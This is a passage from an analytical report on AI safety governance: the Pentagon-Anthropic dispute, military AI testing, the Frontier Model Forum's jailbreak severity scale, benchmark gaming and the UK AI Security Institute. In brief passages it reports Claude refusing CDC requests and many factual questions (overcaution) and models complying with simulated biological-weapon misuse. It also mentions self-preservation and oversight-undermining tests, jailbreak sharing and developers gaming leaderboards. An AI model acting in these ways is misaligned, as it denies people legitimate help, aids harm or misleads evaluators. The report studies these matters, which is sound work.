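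The Pentagon's reasons also changed. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A week later Michael wrote only about future updates, and government lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Changing the argument while keeping the conclusion is one sign of organizational interest, and the lack of any earlier warning is another. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Lin found no record that it had ever raised a supply chain concern.

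The Pentagon still had reason to worry that Anthropic could train future versions of Claude, which the Pentagon will want, to refuse uses the company disapproves of. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic soon worked out a fix. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding and told the Pentagon that it had no objection. Even Lawfare, which found serious legal problems with the label, acknowledged that Claude raised some concerns about the supplier's reliability.

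However, that worry doesn't explain the ultimatum very well. A signed contract does little to reduce the danger that Anthropic will secretly tamper with a future model, and a company that signed under threat might have more reason to tamper. Yet Hegseth was ready to drop the label if Anthropic signed. The contract terms would address only the more ordinary risk that Anthropic would openly refuse to supply something. A government that dislikes a model can simply not buy it, as Anthropic's lawyer told the Washington court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

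The Washington ruling supports this reading too, even though the Pentagon won. In rejecting Anthropic's free-speech claim, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term. Lin thought the cause was Anthropic's public criticism. Under either account, the label did not begin with a discovery about Claude, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Officials most likely chose the label for leverage and then wrote a risk assessment to support it, drawing on a real but more general worry about depending on suppliers.

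This could affect what other developers tell the Pentagon. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and risking the label. Developers now have a reason not to check whether their models are unreliable at picking targets, or to describe the problem as a technical detail if they find it.

### The office Congress created to test weapons independently

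Congress faced a similar problem with weapons in the early 1980s. The armed services ran the operational tests, or realistic trials, of weapons they wanted to buy. Members of Congress complained that the trials were too easy and that bad results reached them late or softened. In 1983 Congress created a civilian Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who works inside the Pentagon but reports both to the defense secretary and to Congress. A major weapon can't enter full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions. The law also generally keeps the manufacturer's employees out of these tests.

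In an early case, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Army's Sergeant York antiaircraft gun in 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it, because operational tests showed that it was hardly better than existing weapons. The director cannot cancel a program, so the office's influence depends mainly on producing a record that the secretary and Congress find hard to ignore.

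In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support, which had supplied much of its technical expertise. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He said the cuts would also save more than $300 million a year.

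Both reasons could be valid. The services and the program offices also test weapons, so some overlap is inevitable. But an independent tester is partly meant to overlap, since a second test adds most when the first tester wants a particular result. A third of the remaining staff are service members, and their later careers depend on the services whose weapons they assess. The reductions applied to every kind of weapon, so they are not evidence of a decision to test AI less. But they came at a bad time for AI testing, because the office had issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems only six months earlier.

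The 1983 law also fits AI models poorly. Congress wrote it for tanks and aircraft, which have a date when full production starts. The Pentagon gets a language model through a contract and may replace it within months, so the point when the director must report may never come. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to put new models into use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for a trial with real units.

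The Anthropic case contains an unusually detailed account of how the Pentagon tests a language model. Cloud companies and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations on each new version of Claude before approving it. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. This account is from an Anthropic executive, but the government relied on it too.

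That is a reasonable separation between seller and tester. But an operational test would show things that answers to realistic prompts can't, such as whether a tired officer notices when the model is wrong. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic also implied doubts about these tests. If they can detect a sabotaged model, the risk from Anthropic was small, and if they can't, every other developer's model poses the same risk, including the ones that replaced Claude.

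### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Hegseth announced the label. The American military used Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

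Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said in June, according to The Next Web, that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The military had said much the same about human control, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

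Software can work as designed and still present an old record as current, and the person who makes the final decision can still approve whatever the screen shows. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That pace doesn't rule out careful checks, because many people can work at once and planners may have checked some of the targets months earlier. If 100 people were reviewing targets at any given moment, each target could have had about 2.4 hours of somebody's time. The public doesn't know how many reviewers there were.

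Everyone who has commented also has an interest to protect. Palantir sells Maven. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and preparing to sell shares, although Amodei's ignorance is plausible because the company can't see military users' prompts. The officials who spoke to reporters could be shifting blame from people to software, or from a new program that their leaders favor to an old database. Only the Pentagon has the records that could settle the question by showing when anyone last checked the site, who put it on the target list, what Maven displayed and who received the warnings.

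The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, nearly nine months after the war began. It may have good reasons, since a full account could reveal how it collects intelligence and chooses targets. But it bought and used the system and is also investigating the result. Until it publishes something, the role of AI in the strike remains unknown, and press accounts are not enough to show that AI caused it.

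### Have arms-race arguments lowered the safety threshold?

Before most of these events, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) made a broader accusation in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations use the idea of a race with China to justify putting AI into military systems that would fail established safety standards.

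Khlaaf and Myers West take as their model Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people exposed and a design target of one per 100 million. He thought technical experts should measure a risk and a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that nobody has set such limits for AI, so the companies that sell it have in effect set their own. The AI Now Institute wants the military to return to its established methods, which test whether a system is fit for a specific purpose. It considers general tests of a model's capabilities a weak substitute.

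Some of what officials have said since then closely fits the argument. Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". In his January strategy, Hegseth went further and told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend. That is a decision about how much risk to tolerate, justified by the need for speed. Developers have moved in the same direction. Axios reported that Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, and would no longer promise to wait if it lost its lead over competitors. But that change concerned rivalry between companies, not military use specifically.

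Other evidence fits less well. Hegseth defended the smaller testing office partly by citing cost and duplication, and an administration that dislikes oversight might have cut it even without a race with China. Khlaaf and Myers West also place most of the blame on AI companies, but in 2026 Anthropic said its model was not ready for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use it anyway. They could answer that a private company should not make that decision either. By Starr's standard, Anthropic was right to report its model's limits, but Congress should decide what to do about them.

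The Cold War comparison also makes the past look better than it was. Starr worked on civilian power stations, but the military kept its most worrying nuclear weapons on alert for sixteen years after Sandia's warning. An arms race could therefore weaken safety even where officials had written numerical limits.

The largest difficulty in showing that the threshold has fallen is that nobody has set one. The public record shows that officials are more willing to accept risk and have fewer independent testers. Determining whether military AI now fails more often would require error rates from before and after the change, which the public record doesn't provide. The Pentagon's findings on Minab would be a place to start.

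## Industry consortia and the tests AI companies share

The United States has no public rule on how dangerous a frontier model must be before its developer has to hold it back, so developers have tried to work out some common standards, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six companies compete for many of the same customers, so each has a reason to expose the others' weaknesses. But all six would lose from strict rules or public alarm about AI in general.

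### How the Forum works

The Forum is a nonprofit in the tax category that covers trade associations. Its tax filing for July 2023 to June 2024, its first year, republished on the site Siviq, shows that dues supplied almost all of its $2 million in revenue and that each voting member could appoint one director. Revenue reached $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Membership had grown from four companies to six, so each probably pays about $500,000 a year. That is a trivial sum for any of them, but losing one member's dues would cut the Forum's income by about a sixth, which would seriously strain its budget.

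The filing lists four of the five directors as independent, which for tax purposes means roughly that the Forum doesn't pay them. All four worked for member companies. The 2025 board has one person from each company, most of them from policy or public affairs, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. In 2024 the Forum promised a global advisory board with members from across the AI world, but its current description of its governance no longer mentions one.

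The Frontier Model Forum says in *Our mission* that it does not lobby, but it does answer government consultations, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. Its members know more than almost anyone about how to test a frontier model, so its technical advice deserves attention, but there is less reason to rely on its reassurance, because advisers who share a bias add little to what the least biased of them would say alone.

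### What its reports settle

The Frontier Model Forum has published guidance on testing models for biological and cyber risks, what a company's safety framework should contain, and the use of outside assessors. According to its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), all six members have published frameworks that treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks have the same basic parts, but each company decides the details of each part itself.

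| Subject | What members have in common | What each company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | A list of parts: key risks, thresholds, tests, safeguards and governance | What its own framework commits it to |
| Tests | Names and categories for the main kinds | Which tests to run and how much to spend on them |
| Thresholds | A core biological threshold that may trigger more tests or stronger safeguards | Whether its model has crossed a threshold |
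| Baseline | Agreement that the problem is unsolved | What to compare a model with when judging the risk it adds |
| Acceptable risk | Agreement that the public should have a say | When to release a model and when to stop |

The last two rows come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). They matter most to a reader who wants to know whether a model is safe to sell. Two companies could follow all the Forum's guidance, get the same test results and still make opposite decisions about release.

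The companies may also get different results in the first place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that developers use different methods, partly because of limited resources. A company can therefore end up with a weaker test when it runs short of time, most likely just before a launch.

In March 2025 the Forum also suggested sorting information from biological safety tests into three tiers: one for the public, one for trusted experts and one for the company alone. Some results are dangerous to publish, but a developer that sorts its own results can also put embarrassing ones in the private tier. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a result was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

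The Forum has done more for independent research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from its four founding members and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Government bodies and academic researchers can also use the test. An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, so the developers' own association now manages money for research into their models' risks.

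### Sharing warnings in private

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities, threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and open only to members. By February 2026 members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next.

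Sharing private warnings about jailbreaks probably makes models safer, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a warning lets every company fix it before attackers hear of it. But outsiders learn little from the arrangement. A commenter on an AI safety forum pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it. The Frontier Model Forum could publish how many warnings members exchanged and how long repairs took without revealing any jailbreak.

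Sharing with the government is voluntary too. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* called for clearer legal protections to encourage this sharing. A month later, Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 went from one Forum member to another and then to the White House. Having a private channel evidently didn't settle what a company should do when it thinks a rival's model endangers the public.

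Members cooperate readily when an outsider threatens their business. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese companies, according to the business article *Frontier Model Forum*. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can spread dangerous abilities without the safeguards. It also helps competitors catch up cheaply, so the companies had both safety and commercial reasons to share.

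### The jailbreak severity scale

On June 30, the day the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic outlined the severity scale it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It soon published a fuller draft.

Under the draft, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores. The total determines its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

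| Criterion | What earns a low score | Who gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other public tools or models can already do the same | Developers whose competitors have comparable models |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | Developers whose safeguards fail on one task at a time |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Developers whose models are hard to jailbreak without expertise |
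| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Developers that can persuade researchers to stay quiet |

Capability gain counts for more than the other three. If a jailbreak scores zero on it, the assessor stops and records CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

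Amazon's finding would probably have scored low, perhaps zero, based on Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The draft therefore makes Anthropic's main argument from June the test for whether the rest of the scoring happens. It has no criterion for what Fable's safeguards were holding back, which was the officials' main worry.

Still, Anthropic's interest isn't needed to explain the rule. Four days before Anthropic published its proposal, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which also gives a low rating to abilities that are already available elsewhere. The paper sets out a different scale, based on how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it survives long conversations and independent work by agents, how dangerous the released material is, and how many people could obtain the technique.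 The larger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity, whereas under a scale that any organization can apply, a developer may be the first to grade the failure of its own safeguards.

The draft does have one rule against generous grading, which lets an assessor raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a problem with no quick fix and a jailbreak that uncovers a new critical flaw in widely used software. A developer that wants a low grade would have to get it through the four scores, which others can dispute.

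The discoverability criterion is harder to defend. If a researcher finds a powerful jailbreak and tells only the developer, the draft gives it a low score, which rises if the researcher publishes it. That is sensible as a measure of today's danger, but other people may find the technique independently. The criterion also gives the developer another reason to want the researcher to stay silent, and gives the researcher some power over a developer that is slow to fix the problem.

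The baseline for capability gain could also distort assessments. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions, measuring the cost of reliably getting each model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. If assessors treat anything an attacker can get from a jailbroken competitor as "already available", one company's weak safeguards would make every other company's failures look less serious.

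The Forum had taken over the scale by November 10, when Ferreira (2026) reported on Version 1.0 in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The headline compared it to CVSS, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The scale's four categories are nearly the same as Anthropic's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes approving statements from executives at every member except Meta, whose absence could reflect disagreement or something as minor as a press office delay.

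The Forum is taking public comments until December 21, 2026. It also plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Until it has those results, it is unclear how much a rating depends on who scored it. A good trial would have a developer, a competitor and a government tester rate the same jailbreaks separately, to check whether developers consistently rate their own failures lower than the other assessors do.

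A rating also needs to lead to action. The companies could agree that a jailbreak is "high" severity and still disagree about whether to take the model offline. Anthropic said it would start work on safeguards immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but that promise covers only its own conduct. Leicht warned in his earlier critique that if worrying test results don't affect releases, everyone learns to ignore the next ones.

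### Many private attempts, one public score

Shared tests have their own weaknesses. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity rather than safety. Users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and developers advertise the resulting rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied about 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers.

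"The Leaderboard Illusion," a 2025 study of the model-ranking site Chatbot Arena, found that the site let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The largest companies also received far more of the site's data. The study estimated that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

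Singh and colleagues found that adding Arena data to a model's training mixture raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The model's general knowledge did not improve in the same way, so it had mostly learned to do well on this kind of test.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked. It also disputed the size of the advantage, which Singh and colleagues had simulated as a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions. LMArena estimated the real gain at about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, and said votes cast after release correct a lucky early score.

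A rough calculation supports LMArena's position on the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a typical error of about 6 points, so the best of 27 identical versions would score about 13 points too high on average. A much larger gain would require real differences between the versions, and the winner's higher score would then be partly deserved.

But a ranking is useful to users only if they get the version that was ranked. Meta's entry, which it had tuned for conversation, ranked second in April 2025. The public version of the same model ranked about 32nd when the site added it, and luck can't explain a gap that large.

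Both sides had something at stake. Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the site, and LMArena was about to raise $100 million. Cohere's interest may be why the study was done at all, and the dispute was useful because each side had to show its numbers. A safety test would be open to the same problem in reverse, because a developer could run a dangerous-capability test on many versions of a model and report the one that looked safest, without readers knowing how many it had tried.

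### Who sees the questions

A company that pays for a test may also get to see its questions. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, introduced the FrontierMath benchmark of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding the same day in a revision of its paper. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding.

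Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted in January 2025 that the organization had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing its arrangement with OpenAI until around the time o3 launched. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and only a verbal agreement prohibited it from training on them.

There is no evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But readers could not allow for OpenAI's position while it was secret, and OpenAI's contract with Epoch let it control when they would find out. Epoch then explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and Epoch prepared a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. OpenAI would still see the questions, which weakens the protection because a company with good mathematicians could work out the answers.

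Epoch also ran its own test of the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. The December figure could still be accurate, because the public model differed from the December one and, as Epoch noted, OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better setup or a different set of problems. But the two scores show how much a developer can gain by choosing the test conditions, even without seeing the answers.

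The government's chemistry test, DualChem, avoids part of this problem. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, published it with CAISI in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it has 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale keeps the data private so that models can't learn it in advance.

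Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. The models answered correctly about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model recognized that a question might have a dangerous use, it usually answered anyway. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit. A wrong answer to a dangerous question can look reassuring, but the next version of the same model may get it right. A correct answer also doesn't prove that a beginner could carry out the work.

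The government chose chemistry, which reduced Scale's control over the subject. But Meta, whose models such a test would cover, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Scale also wants more of this work, and a worrying first result helps sell the next test. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" for other subjects. CAISI's small budget may leave it few ways to get such tests without a partner like Scale.

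### When rivals check one another

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings on August 27.

| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation, undermining oversight | Obeying the right instructions, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming |
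| Worst finding | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons | Claude resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy |
| Favorable finding | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better | Claude did well at following the system's instructions over a user's |

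Both companies reported some results that reflected well on their competitor. Anthropic reported that o3 compared well with its own models, and OpenAI found that its own models refused fewer factual questions than Anthropic's but gave more false answers. Each had tests that the other had not designed its models to pass, which is the main benefit of a second tester.

The exercise also carried fairly little risk for either company. The models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay their launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the findings came out. Both companies also knew that they would publish reports on each other's models, which can make them more careful with facts but also more polite.

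Shortly before the two companies published their joint safety tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. It accused OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of use, which forbid using Claude to build competing products, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. Even with such a promise, a company that can withdraw access for commercial reasons can make a competitor's safety researchers more cautious.

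Rivals seem most willing to check one another when only one company has a flaw and the examiner can reveal it without implicating itself. Amazon's report on Fable 5 and Cohere's work on the leaderboard fit this pattern. Rivals are less interested when every company has the same flaw. A developer that announced that no current safeguard can stop a determined attacker would be criticizing its own product along with everyone else's. Anthropic has come close to saying so, since it expects someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually, so the pattern may not always hold.

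I know of no public evidence that the Forum has suppressed a finding, though a confidential system would leave little evidence if it had. Outsiders can compensate for this by testing all the companies at once, as FAR.AI did. FAR.AI could publish Google's poor result beside Anthropic's good one, whereas a Forum member that found the same weakness would have had reason to tell Google privately.

### Antitrust law

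The companies also have a legal reason to avoid agreeing on when to stop. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing news of a jailbreak is unlikely to violate that law, but a promise to delay their next models looks much more like an agreement to restrict supply. The gaps in the Forum's reports may therefore reflect its lawyers' advice as much as its members' wish to avoid constraints. The Forum spent about a fifth of its first-year budget on legal fees, although some of that presumably went to ordinary setup costs.

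Good intentions are a poor defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

Companies can also use a safety standard to hurt a competitor. In 1980 an American fire safety association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in its model code. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies did have a safety argument, that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, but in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the largest of them could still face an antitrust claim for its part in the vote. The Forum's members could similarly write a severity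 scale that favors their own models over a newcomer's.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

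The subscribers have an interest to protect, since a joint delay would leave them paying for older models, but they still have to show that the companies had an agreement. Courts generally do not treat similar public statements as enough, because companies can reach the same opinion separately. But executives can also use public statements to signal what they would do if competitors did the same, so the case isn't absurd.

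The companies answer that no developer can safely slow down alone. If one spends three more months testing, its customers may switch to a less careful competitor's model. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports "collective action among frontier labs" in combination with government measures.

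An antitrust waiver would remove a legal risk for AI companies, but it would also remove a useful suspicion of their meetings. Companies allowed to discuss delays for safety could use the same meetings to protect their prices or keep out a new competitor. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could let companies share test results and agree on how to measure a risk, while leaving any joint decision about release dates to a government that can order it openly.

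## The UK AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report

Britain hosts the AI Security Institute, a well-funded government body that tests AI and has about eight times CAISI's budget. It also hosts part of the staff behind the International AI Safety Report, whose authors control the text and don't need officials to approve it. The institute and the report's authors still depend on organizations with a stake in what they write.

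### What £66 million a year buys

The AI Security Institute's *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks* reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The institute also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing and can award more than £15 million in grants.

This money pays for the slower kinds of testing. Automated question sets are cheap, but the AI Security Institute warned in 2024 against drawing strong claims from them alone. It also has experts probe models by hand and runs studies comparing people who use a model with people who use existing tools such as internet search. Even with these methods, the institute thought the science wasn't mature enough for anyone to certify a model as safe.

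The institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. This is hard to avoid, because people who understand frontier models mostly learn about them at developers, but it means testers may be judging former colleagues or future employers. Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser. That role gives the institute the direct access to the top of government that Sandia's engineers lacked, but it also puts one of the institute's leaders close to a government that wants AI companies to invest.

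### From safety to security

The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on February 14, 2025. The government said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the institute gained a team on criminal misuse and closer ties with the national security agencies. That month, reports said Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI in order to align better with the Trump administration.

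The new name probably had a political purpose, but the research changed less than a reader might infer from it. The institute still studies whether models can escape human oversight, copy themselves or manipulate people. The word "security" may even protect that work from politicians who dislike the word "safety".

The international network of government testers, which Britain coordinates in 2026, also dropped "safety" from its name. Its members can agree on how to measure an ability without agreeing that it is dangerous. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test, but they have not settled which information to withhold or whether a test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm.

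### Testing companies and courting them

In the announcement of the institute's new name, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could improve British public services, and promised to keep working with the institute on testing. The government signed a memorandum with Anthropic that day. In July 2025 it signed another with OpenAI, which combined possible investment in British data centers with more technical information for the institute. These memoranda are statements of intent, so they don't guarantee the institute access to a model.

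The department that funds the institute also negotiates with the companies whose models the institute tests. Staff could soften a report without a minister asking, because they can see which companies the government is courting. But the arrangement also gives Britain some leverage, because a developer that hopes for government business has a reason to keep letting the institute test its models, which no British law requires.

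The institute says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to how companies develop models and let it support their safety decisions. Developers get the institute's feedback directly, so they can learn of a bad result before the public does. This early feedback may prevent more harm than a critical report after launch. But outsiders can't see the advice or tell whether a company ignored it.

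Some of the institute's public findings are alarming but don't embarrass any one developer. In December 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*, it reported that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work. Developers can use such a finding as advertising. A report that one company's safeguards were poor, published just before a launch, would be better evidence of the institute's independence. Its August 2026 disclosure of the agents' misconduct was more awkward for Anthropic, OpenAI and the institute itself, which makes the disclosure more credible.

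### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to say whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. Ten months later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Google releases the model, calling it "experimental", and within days opens it to all free users |
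| April 3 | A Google product director says a safety report will come with the full launch |
| April 16 | Google publishes a model card with a short section on safety |
| April 28 | Google adds a 17-page document with test results and mentions outside testers without naming them |
| August 29 | Sixty British parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its promise |

Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the parliamentarians demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name its outside testers and the dates of their tests.

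Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK institute. It had said in April that it ran its own safety tests before the release and that experimental versions let it collect feedback before a full launch. That is a weak excuse for a late safety report when hundreds of millions of people can use the experimental version, even if it is a reasonable way to develop software. Google's tests had found that the model improved significantly in areas such as hacking, but not to a dangerous level, so there is no sign that Google was hiding an alarming result.

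Google also told TIME that it had given the model to the institute only after the March 25 release. The statement about outside checks was therefore accurate, but those checks could not have affected the decision to launch. The public learned this five months late, from Google's answer to a journalist. A dated public list of the models the institute receives would have prevented the confusion.

PauseAI UK, the campaign group behind the letter, wants regulation to replace voluntary promises, so a broken promise helps its case. It chose Google partly because DeepMind is based in London. Other developers had similar lapses. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by the time of the letter.

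The government could have made the dispute unnecessary by requiring leading companies to share their safety tests. Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, had said before the 2024 election that he would "require" them to do so. Instead, less than four months after the letter, ministers announced a partnership with Google DeepMind that included plans for an automated science laboratory in Britain and more joint research with the institute.

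### A report whose authors have the last word

The International AI Safety Report collects published research instead of testing models. Governments asked for it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find it a permanent home.

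More than 30 writers prepared the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 30 countries and international bodies nominated people to an advisory panel, which gave "technical feedback only". Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that commented on drafts, and the writers used comments where they thought it appropriate. Under the first edition's rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the chair has the final decision and the report may not recommend policies.

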